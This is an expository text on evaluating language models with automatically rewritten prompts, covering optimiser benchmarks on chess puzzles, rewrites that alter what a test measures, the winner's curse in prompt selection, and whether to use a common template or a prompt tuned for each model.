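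The score also depends on how good the rewriter is. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) ran the same loop five times with each of two rewriters, using Llama 3.1 8B as the target and GSM8K as the test. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the rewriter, the target averaged 84%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across the five runs. With the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, it averaged 61%. Three of the Haiku runs ended below 50%, while the other two produced prompts about as good as Sonnet's best. An evaluator who reports a score from a rewritten prompt should therefore name the rewriter and say how many times the loop ran.

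### Eight models and 559 chess puzzles

The broadest recent comparison, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026), used 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess, half for tuning and half for testing. Each target model received the position as text, with a list of legal moves, and had to name the best move. A puzzle took one to five moves and counted as solved only if every move was right. Every target started with the same instruction, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move."

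The researchers ran six optimisers on eight targets, three times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 55% of the puzzles itself, served as the rewriter. Two of the optimisers, BootstrapFewShot and BootstrapRandomSearch, use no rewriter at all and only add solved examples. COPRO changes only the instruction. GEPA mostly writes instructions, while MIPROv2 and SIMBA can combine instructions with solved examples. These are the percentages of test puzzles solved under the plain prompt and three of the optimisers, with an asterisk for a statistically significant gain:

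| Target | Plain prompt | Examples only (BootstrapRandomSearch) | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84 | 4.95 | 5.66 | 5.90 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27 | 8.77* | 9.30* | not run |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47 | 9.78* | 10.44* | 9.36* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63 | 11.21 | 12.28 | 11.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49 | 14.85 | 16.28* | 15.03 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30 | 33.21* | 27.01 | 33.87* |
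| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72 | no change | 31.48 | no change |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90 | 30.59 | 32.20 | 32.74 |

Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. The largest gain was 7.57 points (about 42 puzzles), for Flash Lite with SIMBA. The best gains for Jev, Qwen and DeepSeek were 10 or 11 puzzles each. The biggest change in the study was a loss of 8.52 points, when the solved examples from BootstrapFewShot took GPT-5.6 Luna from 31.72% down to 23.20%.

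The researchers ran 47 significance tests, one for each combination of model and optimiser, without correcting for the number of tests. About two would be significant at the 5% level even if no prompt had any effect. Fourteen were significant, so chance is unlikely to explain them all, but a single asterisk such as DeepSeek's is weaker evidence than it looks. The tests also account only for variation between three runs on the same puzzles, not for how much the gains would vary on a new set.

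Flash Lite started more than five points behind Luna and Muse and finished ahead of both. Its final lead over Muse's best result is about six puzzles, which is too small to show that it's the better solver. The lead also depended on solved examples. With COPRO and GEPA, Flash Lite reached 29.10% and 27.01% and stayed behind. BootstrapRandomSearch, which has no rewriter, came within a point of SIMBA. So the rewriter contributed little to the change in ranking, and an evaluator who used only zero-shot prompts wouldn't have seen that change.

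The researchers also measured prompt transfer, or how well a prompt refined on one model works for another. They took the best prompt from each of seven models and gave it unchanged to the seven others. The eighth model, Luna, only received prompts because its own best prompt was the original. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and two made no difference. The researchers chose these prompts by their scores on the same test puzzles, which may make the transfers look somewhat better than they would on new puzzles.

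Much of the positive result comes from Jev's best prompt, which helped all seven other models, by 0.18 to 3.10 points. It raised DeepSeek's score to 17.59%, higher than any prompt refined on DeepSeek itself. The other six prompts helped in 24 cases and hurt in 16. Flash Lite's prompt, which had produced the largest gain on its own model, hurt five of the other seven models. An evaluator who refined a prompt on Flash Lite and then ran it on every model would have given Flash Lite an advantage.

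Three of the models that improved on puzzles also played short games against a chess engine, but the average quality of their moves didn't change significantly.

### Rewrites that change what the test measures

Several experiments have caught a rewriter raising the score in a way that an evaluator wouldn't want.

One of the best prompts that Melcer and colleagues found for the liar puzzles said that such puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That is false, because in some of them nobody can tell whether a character is lying. They traced the claim to a model in the loop that had misjudged one of these puzzles. The target model answered "unknown" far too often, so forbidding that answer raised its score and made it look better at logic, even though "unknown" is sometimes correct.

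A rewriter can also fit the prompt to the grader. Yang and Li ran GEPA with gpt-6 as the target on a financial-analysis task, and the score rose from 70.4 to 84.4. The new prompt had a section of style rules that GEPA had reconstructed from the grader's feedback, including the exact form of summary that earned marks. Without that section the score was 80.9, so the researchers attribute a quarter of the gain to the style rules and the rest to better instructions. This split is uncertain because the test had only 20 items and the paper elsewhere gives 89.1 for the same result, a discrepancy larger than the 3.5 points attributed to the rules.

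The rewriting model can also add solved examples to the prompt. The new prompt may be very good, but it is no longer zero-shot. ZERA's rewriter invented worked examples for a set of hard reasoning tasks, with one in the second version of the prompt and three by the nineteenth. GEPA's instructions for HotpotQA included a sample query about the population of Madeira, which is hard to spot in a page of general advice.

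Feedback to the rewriter can add subject knowledge to the prompt. Agrawal and colleagues did this on purpose when they had GPT-4o write code for a new type of AMD chip. Whenever the code failed, their program looked up the relevant part of the technical manuals and passed it to the rewriter. Code written with a single prompt from this process used 26.9% of the chip's vector capacity on average, compared with 4.3% before. This is useful engineering, but the 26.9% doesn't measure what GPT-4o knew about the chip without the manuals.

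Even irrelevant additions to a prompt can change the score. The same researchers ran GEPA in reverse to find prompts that kept the task intact but lowered the score. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. Most of the replies ended with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. This is a worst case, since an ordinary rewrite isn't meant to lower the score, but it's a good reason to read the replies again after a rewrite.

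Rewriters also tend to add special cases. In Chen's comparison, GEPA's prompt for removing private details from users' requests was four times as long as the simple loop's. It contained exceptions taken from the tuning items and scored four points lower on the test. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reports the same problem on competition mathematics, where subject-specific additions helped on the training items and hurt on the validation items. Testing on a separate set of items makes this problem easy to detect, but it doesn't expose a copied rubric or a false claim about the puzzles, because those raise scores on the separate items too.

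### Hazards with weaker evidence

People also worry that a strong rewriter will pass on its own expertise to a weaker target. *Beyond Elicitation* (2025) distinguishes prompts that draw out what a model knows from prompts that supply domain knowledge, and a rewriter can easily supply such knowledge without being asked. But this may achieve little. Yang and Li found that GEPA had added rules on chemical notation and physics for a set of very hard exam questions, but the score on new questions didn't improve. In the chess study, the rewriter solved several times as many puzzles as most of the targets, yet GEPA's long chess instructions never raised any target's score by much more than two points. A fact such as the leap-year rule is easier to pass on than skill at chess, so the evaluator still has to check the rewritten prompt for added facts.

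Another worry is that a rewriter favours models from its own family by writing in a style that suits them. The evidence for this is thin. Yi and colleagues prepared prompts for Llama 3.1 with either GPT-3.5 or Llama itself as the critic and rewriter:

| Critic and rewriter | Hard reasoning tasks (BBH) | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72.9 | 57.3 | 92.6 | 57.9 |
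| Llama 3.1 | 76.9 | 60.7 | 92.7 | 58.3 |

They take the differences as a sign that matching the two models matters. But Llama 3.1 70B is also a stronger model than GPT-3.5, so it may have written better prompts for that reason. If each score comes from 500 items, as in their other tests, a gap of four points could also be due to chance.

Other results are evidence against a family advantage. *Tuning LLM-based Code Optimization via Meta-Prompting* (2025) had three models write prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which then used them to make programs run faster. GPT-4o's prompts ranked best on average, ahead of those Claude wrote for itself. In the GEPA experiments, prompts that Qwen3 8B had refined for its own use raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points, about three quarters of the gain from GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts. In the chess study, where a Gemini model did the rewriting, GEPA helped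 Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite less than it helped the models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A family advantage may still exist for some tasks, so when comparing Gemini with Claude, it is safer not to let either model write the prompt alone.

### Checking a rewrite

The most useful check is to put the two versions side by side and account for every addition. Suppose a rewriter returned the date test's prompt with these changes:

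| New text | What it does | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Use the modern calendar for all dates." | States a condition that the evaluator had already written down | Keep |
| "You are an expert in calendars." | Adds a role | Drop, unless a test shows that it helps every model |
| "Count both the first and the last date." | Changes the task, and contradicts the answer key | Drop |
| "Convert each date to a day number, then subtract." | Supplies a method | Drop |
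| "A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it." | Supplies half of the skill under test | Drop |
| "Example: from 1 May to 4 May is 3 days." | Adds a solved example | Drop |

Only one line remains, and the evaluator could have written it without help. The best reason to use a rewriter is that in other cases it will find a real ambiguity the evaluator missed.

If the value of an addition is unclear, the evaluator can remove it and rerun the test. Yang and Li estimated the effect of the copied rubric this way, and Melcer and colleagues used the same method to find the section that banned "unknown" among the eight in a long prompt.

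The evaluator should then run the old and new versions on every target in the comparison, using the same items. Testing the rewrite only on the model that helped to shape it would have hidden the harm that Flash Lite's chess prompt did to five other models. With the date test's 75 evaluation items, and with the two prompts disagreeing on a fifth of them, a model's score would have to change by about ten points to be significant. A smaller change is no reason to prefer the rewrite. (If each model gets its own rewritten prompt, the comparison also tests how well the tuning went for each.)

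The original prompt and the rewrite should be run at the same time. Yang and Li ran the same prompt on the same model and GPQA questions two days apart, and the score fell from 87% to 65%, which they attribute to a temporary change on the provider's side. If they had run the original prompt on the first day and a rewrite on the second, the rewrite would have looked much worse than the original. They also found that a commercial gateway had silently sent some of their requests to a different model during an outage, and they began checking the model name in every response.

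Finally, the plain draft should remain a candidate as well as the baseline, because a loop that only compares new versions with each other can't detect when the chosen prompt is worse than the draft. For GPT-5.6 Luna, none of the six chess optimisers beat the original sentence on average. In several runs of one optimiser that Yang and Li tested, the chosen prompt scored 13% or 14% on a task where the plain prompt scored 67%.

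## Why the prompt that wins on a small sample looks better than it is

People and automatic optimisers usually choose between versions of a prompt by scoring each one on some items and keeping the one that does best. The winning score tends to be too high, even when the grader makes no mistakes. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the lot was worth.

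### Ten equally good prompts

Suppose an evaluator writes ten versions of a prompt, and the target model's true accuracy is 60% with each. On 20 items, the standard error of each score, its typical distance from the true accuracy, is about 11 points. The ten scores will vary, perhaps from 45% to 75%, and the evaluator picks the version with the highest score.

Each measured score is the prompt's true accuracy plus an error that depends on which items are in the test. These errors average zero over many tests, so the score of a prompt version picked before the test is unbiased. But if all ten versions are equally good, the one with the most positive error gets the highest score. That score is below the true accuracy only if all ten errors are negative, which happens about once in a thousand tests when the errors are independent.

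The size of the bias depends on the standard error s and the number of versions K. If m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal curve, then

expected best score = true accuracy + s × m(K)

For ten versions m is 1.54, so on 20 items the best score should be about 60 + 11 × 1.54, or 77%. (Scores on 20 items come in steps of five points, and an exact calculation gives 76%.) On 200 items s is only 3.5 points, and the expected best score is 65%. These are the expected excesses, in percentage points, for other numbers of versions:

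| Versions tried | m(K) | 20 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24.6 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 27.5 | 8.7 | 3.9 |

Testing 100 versions of the prompt instead of ten raises the bias in the winning score by about 60%, while testing them on 20 items instead of 200 more than triples it. The winning score is less inflated when an optimiser tries 100 prompts on 1,000 items than when a person tries two on 20.

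### Shared items and real differences

The real bias is smaller than the table suggests, for two reasons. The first is that all ten versions answer the same items, so luck that affects every score equally doesn't help any version beat the others. Only the part of the error that differs between versions affects which one wins. If any two versions disagree on a share d of the n items, that part has a standard error of √(d / 2n), so there is no winner's curse if the versions never disagree. For d = 20% and 20 items, the standard error is 7 points instead of 11, and the expected best score falls from 77% to 71%. On 200 items, the expected best score falls from 65% to 63%.

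The second is that some versions really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard result from animal breeding to work out how much. Call the spread of the true accuracies t and the separate part of the error e, both as standard deviations. On average, the share of the winner's lead that is real is

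t² / (t² + e²)

If the true accuracies of the ten versions have a spread of 3 points, the winner on 20 items should lead the average version by about 12 points, but less than 2 of those points reflect higher true accuracy and the rest are luck. On 200 items, it should lead by about 6 points, of which nearly 4 reflect higher true accuracy. The top scorer is still the best choice in both cases.

The bias gets worse when most rewrites do harm and a loop keeps only those that beat the current prompt. If a rewrite is truly 5 points worse and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points, the rewrite will still come out ahead about 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages 2.6 points, although keeping the rewrite lowers true performance by 5 points.

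### Twenty rounds of rewriting

Hu and Tang tested how large the bias gets in practice by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model received its current instruction, a description of the task and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. A program scored these on the same selection items in every round and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The researchers set aside another 600 items for each task to measure the true effect.

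The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types by the kind of answer required), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (solving grade-school arithmetic problems). The starting instructions were as short as "Classify the question." After some exploratory runs, the researchers wrote down their hypotheses and design, then ran each condition eight times with new random seeds. They drew the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so that changing the number of selection items changed only the scoring.

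The table shows the real gain over the starting instruction, measured on the 600 held-out items. It also shows the excess, which is the final score on the selection items minus the accuracy on the held-out items. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
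| Qwen2.5 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The drop was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, which narrowly missed (p = 0.058). Banking77 is also the clearest example of the problem, since with 16 items its score on the selection items rose by 12.5 points over the run while its real accuracy fell slightly.

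The excess built up because the loop kept reusing the same items. With 16 items, the excess averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds (after subtracting the starting instruction's error), 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10, and 13.6 after that. An instruction that scores high by luck is also harder for later ones to beat. This may keep out harmful rewrites, but it may also block small improvements, and Hu and Tang could not determine which effect is larger.

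In a separate group of runs, the researchers scored every candidate on the held-out items and found that most rewrites did not improve the instruction. On TREC, at least three quarters of the first-round rewrites did improve on the one-sentence starting prompt. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger or newer Qwen model as the rewriter made little difference.

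The part of the error that was separate for each comparison accounted for 44% to 60% of the total error variance, and the rest came from the current instruction's own error, which affects all four comparisons equally. The formula predicted the bias fairly well. When a loop accepted a rewrite in the first round with 16 selection items, the measured gain was too high by 9.1 points on average, against a predicted 9.0. Predictions for individual tasks could be well off, and one was 7.0 points when the actual figure was 12.9. The formula is accurate enough to give a rough idea of the bias but not to correct a particular score.

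Starting from a one-sentence instruction might exaggerate this effect, since few evaluators would use one. So Hu and Tang also had the newer Qwen3.5 4B start from a competent instruction. In the four planned runs, selection accuracy in the loops with 16 selection items rose by an average of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. On the held-out items, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. A good starting prompt left less room for real improvement, but luck could still raise the selection score as much as before.

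### The scores that optimisers report

Hu and Tang then measured how much two widely used optimisers overstate their gains, by subtracting the gain on held-out items from the gain on the items used for selection. The first was GEPA, which keeps every prompt that does best on at least one item. Qwen3.5 4B was the target model, and the larger Qwen3.8 27B rewrote the prompts. With 16 selection items, the gain on TREC was 38.8 points on the selection items and 19.2 on the held-out items. On Banking77, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. On GSM8K, where the target already scored 95%, the selection score rose by 6.2 points while the held-out score fell by 0.9. With 256 selection items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points.

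A small selection set is risky in an optimiser for two reasons. Each prompt's score has a larger error, and scoring a prompt takes fewer runs, which leaves more runs for trying others. After 2,250 runs of the target model, GEPA had collected 91 prompts when it used 16 selection items, but only nine when it used 256.

The other optimiser, MIPROv2, draws up a fixed list of instructions and searches among them. Its overstatement was smaller, at about 7 points on Banking77 with 16 items. The prompts it chose there were 1.6 points worse than the starting prompt, although its own scores showed a gain of 5 points.

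This problem affects people who run an optimiser and quote the score it prints at the end. Agrawal and colleagues avoided it in the published GEPA results by measuring them on separate test items.

### Stricter rules for keeping a rewrite

An obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before accepting a rewrite. Hu and Tang tried three such rules in the main experiment, each with 16 and with 64 selection items:

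| Rule | When it accepts a rewrite | Final real accuracy with 16 items, compared with keeping any apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | McNemar's test gives p below 0.05 | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on TREC for the two models |
| Select, then confirm | The best rewrite on half the items also wins on the other half | 1.6 points lower on average |
| Threshold from a pilot | The gain is large enough, given how often rewrites helped in earlier runs | 2.1 points lower on average |

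None of them beat the simple rule over whole runs. The two average differences in the table could be due to chance, but the losses from the significance test on TREC are large, because the test rejected nearly all the good rewrites along with nearly all the bad ones. Across 32 runs with 16 items, it accepted three rewrites, while the simple rule accepted 69.

Using more than 16 selection items adds information, which a stricter rule can't do. On TREC, the loops with 256 selection items ended with real gains 6 to 10 points higher than those with 16. But more items didn't detectably help on GSM8K, and GEPA's real gains didn't grow with the selection set either, probably because the smaller set let it try many more prompts. A small set can therefore be good enough for finding a better prompt, as long as nobody reports the score from it.

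The evidence comes from tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using rewriters with at most 27 billion and loops that changed only the instruction. The researchers tested no agents or programming tasks. The arithmetic of the winner's curse holds for a model of any size, but its inputs will differ. A strong model that gives the same answer under most sensible wordings has a low disagreement rate, so luck has less effect on which prompt wins. Rewrites by a stronger model might also do harm less often.

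### How much gain to expect from noise

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, used larger target models and calculated the gain each optimiser would have shown if none of its prompts were better than the first. They tested GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a page of advice placed in front of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting. The tasks were HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several texts, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

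To estimate the gain from noise, they took the item-by-item score differences between the chosen prompt and the starting one, and shifted them so that they averaged zero. They then flipped signs at random to create fake prompts with no real advantage, and kept the best of as many fakes as the optimiser had tried. They repeated this 20,000 times. These are the results in points for the four runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target:

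| Run | Selection items | Versions scored | Typical gain from noise | Measured gain | Gain on new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

The GEPA rows use the study's combined score for accuracy, format and reliability. In the first three runs, the measured gain was smaller than noise alone would typically produce, and none showed a significant improvement on new items. In the fourth, the measured gain exceeded the 95th percentile for noise (4.9 points), and most of it remained on new items.

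The paper also gives a shortcut formula that replaces m(K) with √(2 ln K), which is too high when K is small. For the first run, the shortcut gives 3.8 points, while the exact m(9) gives 2.7, almost the same as the simulation. An evaluator with a short list of prompts should look up m(K) instead.

The researchers warn that a gain larger than the noise level doesn't guarantee improvement on new items. With Qwen3.8 27B as the target, SkillOpt raised its selection score on HotpotQA by 15.6 points, but the score on new items fell by 3.2. The selection score started at 62.0, while the plain prompt scored 82.2 on the 500 test items. That gap is too large for chance, so the two measurements probably differed in more than the items, and some of the apparent gain may come from an artificially low starting point.

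A higher score that holds up on new items may still not reflect a gain in the skill that the evaluator cares about. With GEPA's prompt, DeepSeek got 18 MATH-500 test problems right that it had got wrong with the plain prompt. On 12 of these, it had originally run out of tokens before giving a readable answer. On the other six, its original answer was equivalent to the correct one but in a format that the grader rejected. So the new prompt fixed under-elicitation, and there is no sign that it made the model better at mathematics.

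### Checking the winner on untouched items

The simplest correction is to score the starting prompt and the chosen one on items that played no part in the choice. Hu and Tang tested this on 151 runs that had used 16 selection items. The typical error below is the root-mean-square difference from the true gain, which averaged 6.2 points:

| Way of estimating the gain | Extra runs of the target | Average bias | Typical error |
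|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own selection score | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same, shrunk by the formula | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 untouched items | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| 64 untouched items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| 128 untouched items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Testing the winning prompt on 64 items that the search had not used removed the bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, using about a tenth of the resources the search needed. Shrinking the loop's gains by the formula took no extra resources and removed most of the average bias, but it left errors of up to 8.5 points on some tasks.

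An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average gain. The formula for paired comparisons gives about the same error for two prompts that disagree on a fifth of the items, so a better choice of prompt wouldn't reduce it much. Measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred untouched items, and many benchmarks don't have that many to set aside.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives the same advice to social scientists who use models to label texts. Its three-way split is much like the International Network's, but sets aside more of the labelled texts (10–20%) for trying out prompts. It also advises researchers to fix the list of candidate prompts before the comparison begins, so that nobody writes a new prompt in response to the results.

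Their guide also explains why cross-validation, the usual remedy in machine learning, is less useful here. Cross-validation trains a model several times on different parts of the data and tests each version on the part left out. A prompt stays the same for every split. If the model's output is repeatable, its answers also stay the same, and splitting the data again only regroups the same marks.

Repeated splitting can still help if the choice of prompt is part of what gets repeated. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method of this kind called SIREN. It starts after the search is over, with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a pool of items that the search never used. It works as follows:

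1. Divide the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
3. Score the prompts on the second half, and take their weighted average.
4. Repeat with new random halves (ten times in the main experiments) and average the results.

A bootstrap then gives a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in the weights as well as in the scores.

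The researchers compared SIREN with the common practice of reporting the winner's score on the whole pool, using 11 open models and the mathematics and law questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On average, the winner's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it. The gap of up to 3.1 points may not all be due to the winner's curse.

Most of that difference arises because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights, which are nearly equal with the settings in the main experiments. Two prompts that score 70% and 60%, for example, get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and the best prompt should beat it even without luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on new data, the average error was 0.22 points for the winner's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Selection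 bias must have been small in these experiments, presumably because the pools were large enough for the number of prompts on the shortlists.

SIREN with these settings doesn't measure what an evaluator needs to know if they plan to use only the single best prompt. That would require a stronger preference for high-scoring prompts. SIREN also needs items that the search didn't use, so it can't help an evaluator who has already used all of theirs. An evaluator who has unused items can instead run the chosen prompt on them once.

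### Editing by hand

Someone who rewords a prompt, checks the score and keeps the better version is doing what an optimiser does, whether or not they intend to. Suppose the true accuracy is 60% whatever the wording, and an evaluator keeps rewording until the score on 20 items reaches 75%. Each attempt has about a 13% chance of reaching it, so if the errors are independent, this takes eight attempts on average. The evaluator will probably believe that the last rewording made the task clearer, even though the score rose by chance.

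People can try eight versions of a prompt quickly. *Exploring Prompt Engineering Practices in the Enterprise* (2024) analysed logs of people editing prompts at work. The average session lasted 43 minutes, with 47 seconds between submissions, and nearly nine in ten submissions changed the prompt. That pace implies dozens of versions in a session.

An optimiser logs every prompt it scores, but people tend to save the versions they like. In *PromptHive* (2024), a study of a tool for writing teaching materials, ten subject experts each ran their prompts about 30 times but saved only about ten versions. Some runs repeated an unchanged prompt, so the experts tried fewer than 30 versions each, but more than they saved. Undercounting the versions makes the estimated bias too small. If an evaluator tried 30 versions on 20 items but later counted only ten, the formula would give an expected excess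 of 17 points instead of 22.

In Communications of the ACM in 2024, Meredith Ringel Morris called this "prompt-hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Her examples include crafting dozens or hundreds of prompts without reporting how many failed, and she stresses that people may do it without realising. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) compares this kind of editing to tuning a model's settings on the test set. A little may do no harm, but the damage grows as people keep editing.

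Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest a check for studies that use a model as a measuring instrument. Researchers publish their prompt, settings and analysis in advance, then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards, so nobody can have tuned the prompt for that model. Thomas and colleagues tried this on two questions that they knew had no true effect. One asked whether people had eaten fewer calories on the second of two days, when each day was equally likely to be lower. A setup counted as producing a false effect if the model picked the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs.

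Of the setups that produced a false effect on one model, 72.7% failed to do so on the next. By comparison, a fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so it would fail to repeat such a result 69% of the time. Many of these false effects were therefore probably due to luck rather than a hidden flaw in the prompt. Checking a result on a second model suits studies whose conclusions should hold for any good model. It is less useful for measuring one particular model, because a prompt may really work better on that model than on the next.

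Like the International Network, Kosch and Feger (2025) ask in *Prompt-Hacking* for a record of the whole process of writing a prompt. The most important entry for the winner's curse is the number of versions scored, including those dropped after a few items. A reader can combine it with the number of items and a rough disagreement rate to estimate how much of the reported gain to expect from luck. An evaluator who has lost count can still compare the first draft with the final prompt on new items, because that check works however many versions came between them.

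## One template for every model or a tuned prompt for each

An evaluator comparing two models can give both the same prompt template to see how they respond to the same instruction, or refine a separate prompt for each to see how well each model does with an instruction that suits it.

With a common template P, the evaluator compares S(A, P) with S(B, P). With separate prompts, the evaluator compares S(A, tune(A)) with S(B, tune(B)), where tune(A) is the best prompt for A that the tuning procedure found. Nobody can try every prompt, so a better one may exist. A model's score with a tuned prompt therefore depends on the tuning procedure as well as on the model.

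### Two templates, two winners

Suppose that P and Q are both sensible templates, and the models score as follows on 1,000 questions:

| Model | Template P | Template Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 64 |
| B | 65 | 73 |

Model A leads by seven points under template P, and model B leads by nine under template Q. Both leads are outside the margin of error, so a larger test wouldn't settle which model is better. If each model gets the template that suits it, B leads 73 to 72, a gap too small to show which is better.

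Suppose the evaluator pilots both templates on A, keeps P because A does better with it, and runs P on both models. The pilot selected a template that suits A, and B scores eight points lower with P than with Q, though the comparison looks fair because both models get the same text. An evaluator who piloted on B would have kept Q and reported the opposite result, and that comparison would have seemed just as fair.

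Tuning changes B's lead over A by the difference between their gains:

B's lead after tuning = B's lead before + (B's gain − A's gain)

With template P, the first model trails the second by 7 points. Tuning adds 8 points to the first model's score and none to the second's, so the first then leads by −7 + (8 − 0) = 1 point. If tuning helps both models equally, the ranking stays the same however large the gains are. Knowing that tuning raised scores by six points on average therefore doesn't help much in judging whether it changed the ranking.

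### The case for each design

A common template takes little work. The evaluator writes, checks and publishes it once, and anyone can rerun the test. The evaluator doesn't search for better wording, so no model can benefit from a lucky search. According to *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025), HELM, a suite of benchmarks and public leaderboards from Stanford, used simple, generic prompts to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". If a model needs special phrasing to do well, most of its users won't know the phrasing.

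The counterargument is that identical wording doesn't test every model under the same conditions. The table above shows that a template can suit one model and handicap another, and an evaluator who has tried it on only one model can't tell which models it suits. People who build products also refine their prompts before launch, so a score under a generic prompt may not predict the performance they will get.

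One objection to tuning is that the score then measures the model and the search together. The search may, by chance, find a better prompt for one model than for another, or the rewriter may add facts or methods to the prompt. The evaluator also has to repeat the work for every new model version. Money is a smaller obstacle than it used to be, at least for short questions. The most expensive optimisation run in the study by Aali and colleagues cost less than $10, and Lesort and colleagues spent about $800 on 141 optimisation runs and 24 baseline tests in chess. Paying staff to check every rewritten prompt for unwanted additions probably costs more than the runs themselves.

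The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates how models produce answers from how evaluators grade them. Evaluators should always grade every model with the same criteria, rubric and grader. Prompts and settings should stay constant when the evaluator wants to know how a particular prompt performs, but may differ when the aim is to find out what a model can do. In that case, each model needs the prompt and settings that let it perform best, because results from a badly matched prompt are little evidence of what the model could do with a better one.

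By this rule, someone choosing a chatbot for people who will type whatever comes to mind should use a common template. A company that plans to refine its prompt should tune a prompt for each model, and so should a government that wants to know what a determined user could achieve.

### Five models and eight tasks

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest published claim for tuning. The team, mainly at the software company SAP, tested five models from 2024 on three public benchmarks and five of SAP's own tasks. They tuned the instruction for each model with TextGrad, using GPT-4o as the critic. The search ran for eight rounds, with three rewrites per round and five examples per rewrite. They kept a new instruction only if it scored higher on up to 100 validation items.

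They then compared the ranking under the original prompt with the ranking under the tuned ones, using Kendall's tau (1 for the same order, around 0 for unrelated orders):

| Task | Test items | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 300 | 0.11 |
| Elementary science (OpenbookQA) | 500 | −0.11 |
| Academic subjects (part of MMLU) | 833 | 0.40 |
| Turning requests into database queries | 56 | 0.00 |
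| Routing queries to the right service | 158 | 0.95 |
| Answering from help documents | 61 | 0.53 |
| Acting as a product consultant | 74 | −0.40 |
| Extracting data from delivery notes | 96 | 0.40 |

The mean is 0.23, and Sadjoli and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a model for an application should first tune the prompt for each candidate.

A mean tau of 0.23 is weak evidence of a thorough reshuffle, because each ranking contains only five models. Five models form only ten pairs, so a single swap between neighbours changes tau by 0.2. If the two rankings were unrelated, tau would still vary from task to task with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Based on the spread of the eight tau values, a 95% interval for the mean runs from about −0.1 to 0.6, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

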